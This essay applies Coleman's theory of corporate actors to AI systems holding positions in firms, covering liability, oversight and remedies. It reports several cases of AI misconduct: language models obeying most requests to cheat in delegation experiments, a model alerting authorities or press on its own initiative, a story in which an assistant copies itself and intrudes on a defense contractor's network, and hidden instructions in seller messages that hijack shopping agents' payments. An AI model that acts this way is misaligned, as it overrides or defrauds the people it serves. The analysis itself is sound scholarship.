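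*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also considers a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost influence. It rates human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1, and notes that formal authority could outlast real influence. Coleman's measure has the same range but is calculated from control and interest, while this scale depends on an assessor's judgment of which kinds of influence matter. The paper treats disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence, a condition that Coleman's equations cannot express. A figure of 0.11 describes the distribution of power at one moment and would be the same whether people could reverse the change next year or never.

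*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection has some force in Coleman's model. When *a* has fallen to 0.4, persons still have a third of the power, and they might use it to stop *a* from falling further, as dockworkers have done by bargaining for limits on automated ports. But persons would have to act together before their position weakens, while each company and customer has a reason to accept the next machine.

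Another critique, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, accepts Kulveit and colleagues' model but disputes its starting conditions. Starting conditions also matter in Coleman's model. As *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the power of persons who begin with a fifth of the goods falls from 0.57 to 0.30, while the power of those who begin with none falls from 0.50 to 0.11.

### Labor's share of income

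If corporate actors need people less, labor's share of income should fall. This share is the part of what businesses produce that goes to employees as wages and benefits, and it equals *a* in the worked example without owned goods. In American business outside farming, it was about 63 percent in 2000 and about 57 percent in the mid-2010s. By the third quarter of 2025, it had fallen to about 54 percent, the lowest in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1947. With these figures, the formula gives persons' power as 0.44 in 2000 and 0.40 in 2025.

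The decline is consistent with Coleman's thesis, but it is poor evidence about machine occupants because about two-thirds of it happened before companies had AI agents to put in positions. David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that much of the decline came from the growth of very successful firms that need few workers for each dollar of sales. Other economists attribute much of it to changes in how the national accounts treat software and research. Either explanation could account for the decline up to the mid-2010s, even if no machine had filled a position.

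Labor's share also combines the pay of very different people. An AI researcher who earns $10 million counts as much as 200 clerks who earn $50,000 each. A company could replace all 200 clerks and pay the savings to one researcher without changing labor's share. A better test would follow particular departments before and after machines took over their positions, and compare total pay with what each department produced. The software company whose developers now let AI write most of their code appears to have employed more developers by the end of the period, the opposite of what we would expect if *a* were falling.

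History gives a broader reason to doubt that *a* will fall to 0.1. Machines took over most American farm work, but labor's economy-wide share of income did not collapse, because employers created new positions for people. For *a* to fall that far, machines would have to fill most of the new positions too. That may happen if AI systems learn new work faster than people do, but there is no evidence of this yet in the labor-share figures.

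### Gains that reach consumers

Economists often answer worries about automation by pointing to competition. If machines make claims handling cheaper, rival insurers will cut their premiums, and the gains will go to customers. The historical record strongly supports this. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations in the American economy between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

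Suppose an insurer has $10 million a year left after claims and supplies. It pays $6 million in wages and keeps $4 million as profit, so labor's share is 60 percent. It then replaces workers who earn half of those wages with machines that cost $2 million a year, and competition forces it to pass the $1 million saving on to customers. Its profit is still $4 million. The machine vendor pays $0.5 million of that $2 million in wages. Across the two companies, labor now receives $3.5 million out of $9 million, or 39 percent.

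If vendors also compete, the fee might fall to $0.6 million, saving customers another $1.4 million. Labor would then receive $3.5 million out of $7.6 million, or 46 percent. Competition would save customers $2.4 million a year and prevent the vendor from making a large profit, but labor's share would still be well below 60 percent.

Competition also has less effect on power than on prices. In the worked example, the power of persons depends on *a*, not on the number of corporate actors. If eight equal companies divide the corporate share at *a* = 0.1, each has a power of 0.11, as much as all natural persons together. Real competition gives customers some extra influence, because a company that fears losing them has to consider their wishes. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues count consumer choice among the ways people control the economy.

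But a customer can influence an insurer only if she has money to take elsewhere. For most people that money comes mainly from work, or from a pension earned by working. A policyholder whose job is safe gains from the lower premium. A policyholder who was one of the claims handlers may save $100 a year on her insurance after losing a salary of $50,000.

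## Who answers when no person holds the position

If a machine rejects a policyholder's valid claim, a lower premium does not settle the grievance. If a human handler had rejected it, the policyholder could have complained about her, and she might have objected to the rejection before carrying it out. When a machine holds the position instead, someone else has to answer for what it does.

### Where an organization's restraint comes from

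Coleman devoted a chapter of *Foundations* to the responsibility of corporate actors. It starts with the responsible actions of natural persons, then covers the social origins of corporate responsibility and changes inside the corporation, and ends with the question of which conception of the corporation is best for natural persons.

Responsibility is a problem for a corporate actor because its principals and its agents are different people. A man who cheats his neighbor keeps the money and has to live with what he did. When an insurer cheats a customer, the shareholders gain without knowing about it, while the handler who rejects the claim knows but earns the same salary either way. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, reportedly asked how anyone could expect a conscience from a corporation, which had no soul to damn and no body to kick.

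Coleman's theory suggests three restraints on a corporate actor, though he did not list them himself. Outsiders can punish the organization through fines, lawsuits or boycotts, the organization can bind itself with internal rules, and the people in its positions can act on their own scruples. The first two also depend partly on those people. A fine, for example, changes an insurer's conduct only if someone inside minds losing the money and has the authority to respond.

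Geser views organizations more favorably, crediting them with a greater capacity than individuals for responsible action based on norms. There is a good case for this, since an insurer can write a rule down, train people in it, keep records and apply the same rule for thirty years, whereas a person's conscience may vary with how tired he is. Machines in these positions might even improve this kind of responsibility by applying a fair instruction as carefully to the ten-thousandth claim as to the first, though they may apply an unfair instruction just as carefully.

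The philosopher Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, argues that corporations themselves are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable agents, meaning roughly that others can reason with them and hold them to what they say. On this view, a bank's responsibility depends on whether it can explain its decisions and stand by its word, not on whether any employee feels guilty. The bank may find this harder when a decision came from a machine that nobody there fully understands.

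### What an organization loses with the occupant

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted installing software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognized an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The software did what the engineers had designed it to do, in every car, for years. Most of the people who knew about it went along, and some of them destroyed documents. But according to American court papers, one employee told California's regulators about the software in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions. A federal judge in Detroit later sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years.

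A machine can talk to regulators, as the employee did, only if somebody has made it able to. Some AI systems refuse harmful requests because their vendors trained them to, and a few have gone further. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities or the press to apparent fraud at invented companies when testers gave it suitable tools and told it to take initiative. But a company that dislikes this behavior can look for a vendor whose system doesn't do it, which is much easier than finding a claims department where nobody would ever report wrongdoing.

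Personal punishment, such as prison, can also stop conduct that a fine on the organization would not. Suppose an insurer can gain $5 million by rejecting valid claims, with a 10 percent chance of a $20 million fine. The expected fine is $2 million, so the scheme is still profitable on average. The manager who carries it out might get a $50,000 bonus and face a 10 percent chance of several years in prison. She would probably refuse, because she receives a hundredth of the gain but would serve the whole sentence herself. Shame can stop such conduct even earlier, without an investigation.

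If machines fill the lower positions, this pressure falls only on the people who instruct them. That may have some advantage, because an executive who wants valid claims rejected has to put this in the machine's instructions, where a prosecutor can later find it. He might have conveyed it to human subordinates with a remark over lunch. This advantage depends largely on whether he has to ask for the dishonest act or can set a goal and let the machine find a way to meet it.

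It would also be a mistake to rely too heavily on human occupants. They can refuse improper orders and report misconduct, but an organization can punish them for doing so. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized, largely because managers had set very high sales targets. The bank fired about 5,300 people over the affair, and some employees said it had fired them for reporting the practice.

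### Experiments on delegated cheating

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. When they reported the number themselves, about 95 percent were honest.

Other participants had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it. Some wrote explicit rules, so to cheat, they had to specify, for example, that the machine should report a six whenever the die showed a two. About 75 percent of this group stayed honest. Those who chose the machine's training data cheated more. Another group only set a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and fewer than one in six of them were fully honest.

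With the dial, participants could get a dishonest result without describing a dishonest act. This fits Coleman's division of the corporate actor fairly well, because the participant kept her interest in the money but handed over the action. She therefore had less to reproach herself for than someone who typed in a lie.

People also wrote instructions in ordinary language, which went to both human agents and large language models. They did not consistently ask machines for more cheating than they asked of humans, but human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, while the language models carried out a clear majority, and in some cases more than 90 percent. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which agents reported income for tax. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, which worked better than a general reminder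 to be ethical but usually did not stop all of it.

A rough calculation, not from the study, shows how much this could matter in a department. Suppose eight human handlers each have a 40 percent chance of obeying an order to reject valid claims, and decide independently. The chance that all eight obey is about 1 in 1,500. If eight machines each had a 90 percent chance of obeying and were also independent, the chance that all eight obey would be 43 percent. But they probably run on the same model and receive the same instructions, so the true figure may be closer to 90 percent. A single refusal matters mainly because the person who refused may tell somebody, since it saves few claims by itself.

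There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to firms. The participants were strangers playing for small sums. Real handlers have managers, depend on their wages and see what their colleagues do, so they would probably obey more often, and their decisions would be less independent of one another. Firms also have auditors and lawyers, whom the experiment left out. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. Wells Fargo also shows that a vague and demanding target can lead human subordinates to act dishonestly. The experiments are good evidence that people ask for more cheating when they can ask for it vaguely, but much weaker evidence of how many human refusals a real company would lose by automating.

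### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt booked, flew and applied, but the airline refused.

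Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for statements by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

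Nobody at Air Canada had made the statement, and the tribunal did not need to find someone who had. In Coleman's terms, it treated the dispute as one between Moffatt and the corporate actor, and left the airline to manage its own positions. The ruling also fits Pettit's argument. If an airline could disown whatever its chatbot told customers, nobody could hold the airline to its word, and it would no longer be conversable in his sense.

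The case was easy in some respects because Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, which anyone could compare with the airline's policy. A small business turned down by a loan agent may have no evidence that anything went wrong. Moffatt also waited about fifteen months for his money, and most people would have given up over a few hundred dollars. An airline that loses one such case in a thousand has little financial reason to repair its chatbot. The decision also does not bind other courts, though its reasoning is hard to fault.

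OpenAI gave a different kind of answer in 2026, when it appeared at an Australian parliamentary hearing to account for an AI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. A parliamentary committee can make a company explain itself in public, and the company's witnesses can feel embarrassed even if the agent cannot. But the committee does not award damages as a tribunal does, and it can ask questions only after somebody has noticed the access and legislators have found time for a hearing. It also cannot usefully question the agent that occupied the position. A human intruder might explain what he was looking for, but the company's witnesses have to work this out from the agent's records.

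### Making organizations pay

The simplest legal answer is to hold the organization that uses a machine liable for what the machine does. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that the law already does this for electronic contracts. Computer programs have made trades and bought goods for decades, and statutes such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make the resulting contracts binding without treating the programs as persons.

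The comparison with a pen works well for a fixed formula but less well for an agent that decides what its instructions leave open. Many liability rules require the injured person to show that someone was careless. Moffatt could show this because two statements on the airline's website contradicted each other. When a loan agent misjudges one applicant out of a thousand, it may be that nobody was careless, because the bank may have tested the agent sensibly and supervised it as well as anyone could.

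In *People and Persons* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the legal scholar Eric Orts proposes removing that requirement. He would apply strict liability, under which the injured person need only show that the machine caused the harm, and divide the liability between the producers and users of AI systems. He compares this to the old rule for dangerous animals, under which a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does, however good the cage was. Orts might also require insurance and a review of new systems before they reach the public.

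Liability for producers is important because one vendor may supply machines for many organizations. Suppose a defect causes policyholders to lose $1,000 a year at each of 1,000 insurers, or $1 million in total, and the vendor could fix it for $100,000. If only the insurers are liable, the repair is worth $1,000 to each of them, and each would prefer that another insurer spend its time pressing the vendor. This is an ordinary free-rider problem. Coleman's chapter includes a section on free riders in corporate responsibility, although this example is not his. If the vendor bears half the loss, it saves $500,000 by spending $100,000. Competition between vendors would also help, provided insurers could tell which system had the defect.

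A European directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, so producers are liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so someone in Moffatt's situation or a roofer who did not get a loan could not use it.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that any such arrangement will hold. He argues that sanctions do not motivate autonomous AI, that its operations do not come from a legal actor, and that calling them legal or illegal is therefore a category mistake. His term "a-legality" describes conduct to which neither label applies. He is probably right that threatening today's machines with punishment accomplishes little. But the tribunal in *Moffatt* held the airline responsible for its chatbot without having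 to decide whether the chatbot itself had broken the law.

Veitch's argument is more persuasive where no such organization exists. One of his examples is software agents that can hold and spend money on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept on many computers. If the people who started such an agent are anonymous or have lost control of it, a court may have nobody to send its judgment to. A loan agent at a licensed bank is a very different case, because a regulator knows where to find the bank.

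### Putting a person beside the machine

Legislators can also require that a person remain involved. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Organizations using these systems must assign the oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those persons must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it and stop the system. They should also be aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

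These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The list also has gaps. It includes systems that judge the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it would cover a roofer who borrows in his own name but apparently not one who borrows through his company. In insurance, it covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, but not a department of machines that decides motor and house claims. EU data protection law does give people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions about them, but they usually have to ask for it.

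Where a duty of oversight does apply, it may create a position whose occupant can do little. The bank clerk who has to approve 160 loan files a day could read only 24 carefully. Checking every file that way would take seven people, and the bank would save nothing by using the machine. The Act does not require such a check, since it scales oversight to the risk. It generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd.

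The clerk may also get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also faulted Uber, which had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

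Vasquez was a natural person who could be ashamed and whom a court could punish, so the last of the three restraints was nominally present. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always works, which people do badly. An overseer restrains a corporate actor only if the organization gives her enough time and lets her stop the machine without harming her career. Otherwise she mostly protects the organization, which can blame her afterwards.

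### A legal person run by machines

A more radical answer is to create an organization for the machines themselves. *How to Count AIs* starts from the practical problem that nobody may know which AI did something. In its opening story, a household's AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection, then makes seventeen copies of itself and works with agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the companies accepts that its own agent was responsible.

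The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a person who should answer for it, much as banking rules connect a payment to a customer. "Thick" identity picks out an AI, or a group of them, with stable goals of its own, so that the law can penalize the right one. The paper considers thin identity insufficient because AI systems already make countless decisions that no human considers or approves, and people cannot supervise them closely enough to prevent every harm.

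Its solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Every legally valid action would need the A-corp's digital certificate. The owner would first give this certificate to an AI manager, which could then give other AIs narrower permissions, such as to spend up to a certain amount. An A-corp would have positions and occupants in Coleman's sense, and could satisfy his definition of a corporate actor without any employees.

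The A-corp is meant to restore deterrence. Whatever goals the AIs have, they need money and computing power to pursue them, and the A-corp holds both. If it has to pay damages for harming somebody, the AIs have fewer resources for pursuing their goals. This gives them reason to obey the law and to keep out other AIs that might waste or steal the resources. A-corps that choose their members badly should eventually run out of money and disappear. According to the paper, this would work even if no AI were conscious or cared about the law for its own sake.

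This argument works only if machines have goals and plan for them over long periods. But the insurer with machines in its claims department has fewer account balances to keep positive only if those machines have no interests. An organization cannot rely on both assumptions. If the threat of losing money deters machines, they also have something to gain or lose from their positions, and the insurer may have to satisfy them as well as their vendor. If they have no interests, damages against an A-corp would affect its owners but would not directly deter the AIs that run it.

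Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, makes a more limited case for machines as managers. American law requires the directors of a corporation to be natural persons, but it lets other legal persons manage partnerships and limited liability companies. An AI could therefore manage such a firm in its own right, rather than as the firm's property, if the law made it a legal person. Rhee would restrict this to private firms that are not corporations, because corporations can do more damage. He discusses requirements for registration, capital to back limited liability, and ways to remove an AI manager. He thinks the change is desirable only if an AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool, and he expects it to have self-awareness first.

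Chesterman thinks that lawmakers could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now. A corporation's decisions can eventually be traced to the human beings who make it up, whereas even the people who built an AI may be puzzled by its conduct. Orts makes the same distinction. Chesterman's main worry is that people would hide behind "synthetic fronts". If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot suggests that he is right to expect companies to try this. That argument would have had a much better chance if the chatbot had been a legal person.

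The A-corp partly meets this objection, because it owns property and has human owners whom a court can find. How well it does so depends on how much property it owns. Suppose an A-corp with $100,000 can earn $20,000 from an action that has a 5 percent chance of causing $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, five times the gain, but the A-corp can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is only about $5,000. A purely calculating manager would go ahead. The threat of damages would deter that manager only if the A-corp had at least $400,000 to lose, and an A-corp with exactly that much could cover only a fifth of the harm. Compulsory insurance for the full $2 million would pay the victim, and it would deter the A-corp if the premium reflected the risk.

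The owners would not necessarily make up the difference. Under the proposal, they could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That leaves out the cases that most need an answer, in which the machine did something nobody could have expected. An owner might even prefer to know as little as possible about what his A-corp was doing.

Roman law dealt with a similar problem in the much crueler setting of slavery. Chesterman mentions that some scholars compare AI systems to Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. A creditor could generally recover from the master only up to the value of the fund, but if the master had authorized the particular transaction, he was liable for the whole debt. A modern version of the rule would limit the liability of an A-corp's owner only for business he had truly left to the machines, which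 would give him a further reason to leave them as much as he could, unless the law also required a large enough fund.

Chesterman is closer to the A-corp proposal than their positions on personhood suggest. He accepts that lawmakers might create corporate structures for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability is open and the usual rules for corporations apply, including the rule that courts may reach the owners in cases of fraud. He also wants organizations that use AI to keep traceable records and set money aside for potential harm. An A-corp with enough money set aside would be a tolerable defendant, but it would be much less attractive to anyone who wanted one to avoid paying damages.

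## Ways to return power to natural persons

When an organization pays damages, it compensates the person it harmed, but she usually has no more power over it than before. In *The Asymmetric Society*, Coleman proposed reallocating rights, which would change the balance of power before any harm occurs.

### Exit, voice and design

Coleman follows his account in *Foundations* of how power drifts to corporate actors with a section on how persons can withdraw usage rights "through Voice and Exit". The economist Albert Hirschman made these terms famous in 1970. Exit means leaving an organization, and voice means trying to change it from inside by complaining, protesting or voting.

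Exit seems to return a usage right only if the resource leaves with the person, though this is an inference, not Coleman's own qualification. An employee who quits takes her labor with her, and a depositor who closes his account takes his money. But a shareholder who sells his shares takes nothing out of the company. Another investor replaces him, and the managers still control the same factories.

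Coleman may have liked school vouchers, the most concrete proposal in his 1973 book, partly because a family with a voucher takes its share of the school's funding when it leaves. But parents can gain control without their children learning more. In Louisiana, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters found in 2018 that children who used a voucher to attend private school scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower in mathematics after a year, a large drop. In *Loss of Power*, Coleman described persons who gave up usage rights to get benefits, whereas these families seem to have gained control over schooling and unintentionally lost some of its benefits.

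Kirkus Reviews also found vaguer suggestions in the 1973 book, including countervailing power inside each corporate actor, more power for owners and parents, work for children and disabled people, and a communal spirit in which people attend to matters close at hand. The reviewer disliked the book and may have made the list sound odder than it was. Countervailing power inside the organization is a form of voice, similar to what worker representatives on company boards are supposed to provide.

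The last chapter before the mathematical part of *Foundations* pairs nation-states with voice and multinational corporations with exit. This makes sense for most people, who can vote in their country more easily than they can leave it, while the reverse is true of a company. If machines fill most positions, an employee who leaves will do the company little harm. Voice then becomes more important, but employees the company doesn't need will have it only if they have a legal right to be heard.

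Coleman also hoped that his theory would help people design institutions. For example, he suggested in his 1992 presidential address that the state put a bounty on each child, payable to parents or anyone else who improved the child's prospects. He was trying to change what actors want as well as what they control, and the bounty would give somebody a material interest in the child again, as the family farm once did.

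Coleman did not design these remedies for positions filled by machines. Four current measures address that problem more directly, and they change different quantities in his theory.

### Decisions reserved for persons

In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone entirely to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions at work the previous October, partly because he thought it covered too many harmless tools.

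A rule that a natural person must agree before a company can dismiss anyone adds a party whose consent is needed, but it hardly changes the company's interest in human labor. If a company with 10,000 employees dismisses 500 of them a year and a manager spends two hours on each case, the rule preserves 1,000 hours of human work a year, or about half of one full-time job.

The evidence on whether such reviewers use their authority is discouraging. From 2014 to 2019, Polish labor offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The program may have been right in most of the other cases, but clerks who agreed with it that often can't have been much of a check on it.

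A professional license does not guarantee a real review either. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a program over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the program sped up payment for routine care. If the figure is right, the doctors signed every rejection while exercising almost no medical judgment.

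The strongest objection to reserving decisions for persons is that the company chooses the person, sets her workload and can replace her if she refuses too often. The employee who is about to lose his job has no say in these choices. Courts can sometimes recognize when a review is only nominal. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that human involvement in Uber's decisions to cut off several drivers was little more than symbolic. But the drivers had already lost their accounts and had to sue to get that ruling.

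The rule would shift more power if the reviewer did not depend on the employer. For example, the law could let a dismissed worker take the case to an outside arbitrator, who could reinstate him. The company would then have to persuade someone whose job it did not control. Employers would resist this because it would cost more and take longer.

### Workers on the board

German law gives employees a vote on their company's decisions, an arrangement called codetermination. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. Shareholders can ensure that the chair comes from their side, and the chair has a second vote in a tie. In most companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the board.

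In Coleman's terms, board seats give workers some control over the company's resources. Decisions usually still don't require the workers' consent, because the shareholders' representatives can win a vote if they stay together. Their consent would be required if workers and shareholders had equal numbers of seats and neither side had a casting vote.

The best evidence on giving workers board seats comes from a change in German law. Stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees had to give workers a third of their board seats only if they had registered before August 10, 1994. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies registered before and after that date. They found no sign that worker representatives raised wages. Companies with worker representatives invested more in capital, and capital's share of income rose.

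Studies of other countries give similar results. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found that a 1991 Finnish law had at most small positive effects on job quality. In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that workers in companies with employee directors earned more, but that the difference disappeared after accounting for company size and unionization.

These findings count against the fear that worker directors will drive investors away, but they also give little evidence that minority seats shift much power. Worker directors can affect things other than wages, such as how much warning employees get before a department closes, but if workers had gained a lot of control, we would expect some of it to appear in their pay. Equal representation may shift more power. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid estimated in 2004 that German companies with equal representation traded at a 31 percent discount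 to those where workers held a third of the seats. The companies with equal representation were larger, though, so other differences may explain part of the discount.

The bigger difficulty is that automation removes the employees who vote. Suppose a German insurer has 2,400 employees, who elect half of its board. If it replaces 70 percent of them with machines, the remaining 720 will be entitled to elect only a third. After another 250 jobs go, the company will have no legal duty to give the remaining 470 employees any seats. The workers lose formal control as the company's need for their labor declines. Legislators could tie the seats to revenue instead of headcount, but then a few employees might elect half the board of a very large company, and they would have little reason to act for the people who had lost their jobs.

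German works councils, which employees elect at the workplace, have a more specific power. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, and an arbitration panel decides if they cannot agree. Here the law does add a party who must consent. But the right covers only technology that can monitor employees, and a machine that replaces an employee no longer monitors her. In January 2024, a Hamburg labor court held that a company did not need its council's agreement to let employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

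### Owning the machines

Persons who can no longer sell much labor could instead own part of the capital that replaced it. In the worked example of Coleman's equations, control of a fifth of all goods raised persons' power from 0.11 to 0.30 when corporate actors had little use for labor. Ownership changes control directly, but only if it brings votes or claims that people can enforce.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed one version in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and a national fund would distribute money and shares to all adult citizens. If citizens kept every share, they would own a fifth of these companies after about nine years. But a person who needs to pay rent may sell her shares, and control then passes to the buyer.

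Czechoslovakia tried something similar in 1992, when it privatized much of its industry by selling citizens cheap books of vouchers that they could exchange for shares. About 8.5 million people took part. They placed roughly 70 percent of their voucher points with investment funds, some of which had promised them ten times their money back. Ownership became widespread, but a small number of fund managers, several of whom worked for banks, controlled much of what people owned. Some managers later stripped their funds of assets.

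A permanent public fund avoids this early sale, but it is itself a corporate actor that holds the usage rights on its members' behalf. This seems the most serious objection to collective ownership from Coleman's point of view. Norway's oil fund, for example, belongs to the Norwegian people and votes at the meetings of thousands of companies. Individual Norwegians influence those votes only by electing the parliament that sets the fund's general rules.

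A company can also separate votes from income. Alphabet, which owns Google, has issued a class of shares that receive dividends but have no votes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that elect directors but pay no dividends. The trust gives control to people without a financial stake in the company, but they are a handful of trustees whom the public does not elect. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *Windfall Clause*, under which AI developers would sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The contract would create an enforceable and perhaps very valuable claim on income, but no votes.

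Even voting shares may give their owner little control if someone else has a majority of the votes. Suppose a public fund holds a fifth of a company's votes, and four other shareholders hold a fifth each. The other four can vote for or against a proposal in 16 combinations, and the fund's vote decides the result in 6 of them. If a founder holds 51 percent of the votes instead, the fund's vote never decides the result, although its dividends are the same. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares.

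In November 2025, Norway's fund voted its stake of about 1 percent in Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion. More than 75 percent of the votes supported the package. The fund exercised its usage right in public, but its vote did not change the outcome.

### AI agents that bargain for individuals

The AI that fills an insurer's positions could also work for its customers. A personal AI agent might read the whole policy, compare fifty insurers and dispute a rejected claim for as long as necessary. This would give natural persons some of the patience and knowledge that only organizations used to have when they dealt with corporate actors.

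In Coleman's basic model, giving people personal agents to negotiate for them would change nothing, because all actors trade at the same prices and a skilled negotiator gets no more than a poor one. In practice, people overpay because they don't know what others pay, or abandon claims because the form is forty pages long. A personal agent could reduce such losses, but it would not make an insurer need its customer's labor or give the customer any control over the insurer's capital.

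Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had one language model agent bargain as the buyer and another as the seller over 100 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both knew the retail price. The seller also knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from well above retail to below wholesale, where no sensible deal was possible.

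Stronger models got better deals. Buyers with a weaker agent than the seller's paid about 2 percent more, or about $600 on a $30,000 car. Sellers with the weaker agent made about 14 percent less profit. Some buyers' agents also went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents sold below cost.

A car dealer's main advantage over a customer is that he sells 1,000 cars a year, not that he can afford better AI models. A customer who could save $600 would gladly pay an extra $5 for a stronger agent. But the dealer can try several models and sets of instructions, compare the results and keep the best, while the customer buys one car every eight years and never learns what another agent would have paid. The inequality of information that Coleman described would then survive as inequality of knowledge about agents.

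Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market of 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. Customers wanted a meal or home repairs with particular features, and their agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid. Welfare was the value of what customers got minus what they paid. With a good search tool, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare.

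More choice made the results worse. When the search tool returned up to 100 businesses instead of three, the welfare score fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 for GPT-5 and from 1,800 to 600 for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents did not look much further despite the extra options. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality, and a large company can easily pay for fast replies.

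The researchers also had some businesses cheat, for example by inventing awards or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the cheating businesses when the messages contained hidden instructions. All the models in both studies are now out of date, and newer ones are probably harder to fool. But sellers can use newer models too, so the customer's position depends on which side gains more from them.

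A personal AI agent also has a supplier, usually a corporate actor with its own interests, which may well earn a commission even if the agent does not. Such interests can affect how well an agent serves a client. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found in 2008 that American real estate agents sold their own homes for 3.7 percent more than comparable homes they sold for clients, and waited 9.5 days longer to do so. An agent who persuades a client to wait for another $10,000 might personally earn only $150 of it.

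In September 2025, OpenAI began letting American ChatGPT users buy from some online shops inside the chat. The merchants paid it a fee for each sale. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed, but customers had no practical way to check. A supplier of AI agents has less reason to steer its customers if they pay it a monthly subscription than if merchants pay it a commission. The law could also require suppliers to act loyally toward the people their agents represent, as lawyers and trustees already must.

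Corporate actors can also refuse to deal with a person's agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. Amazon argued that the agent did not identify itself, and Perplexity called the suit bullying. If a shop can admit only its own agent, customers will bargain through an agent supplied by the shop.

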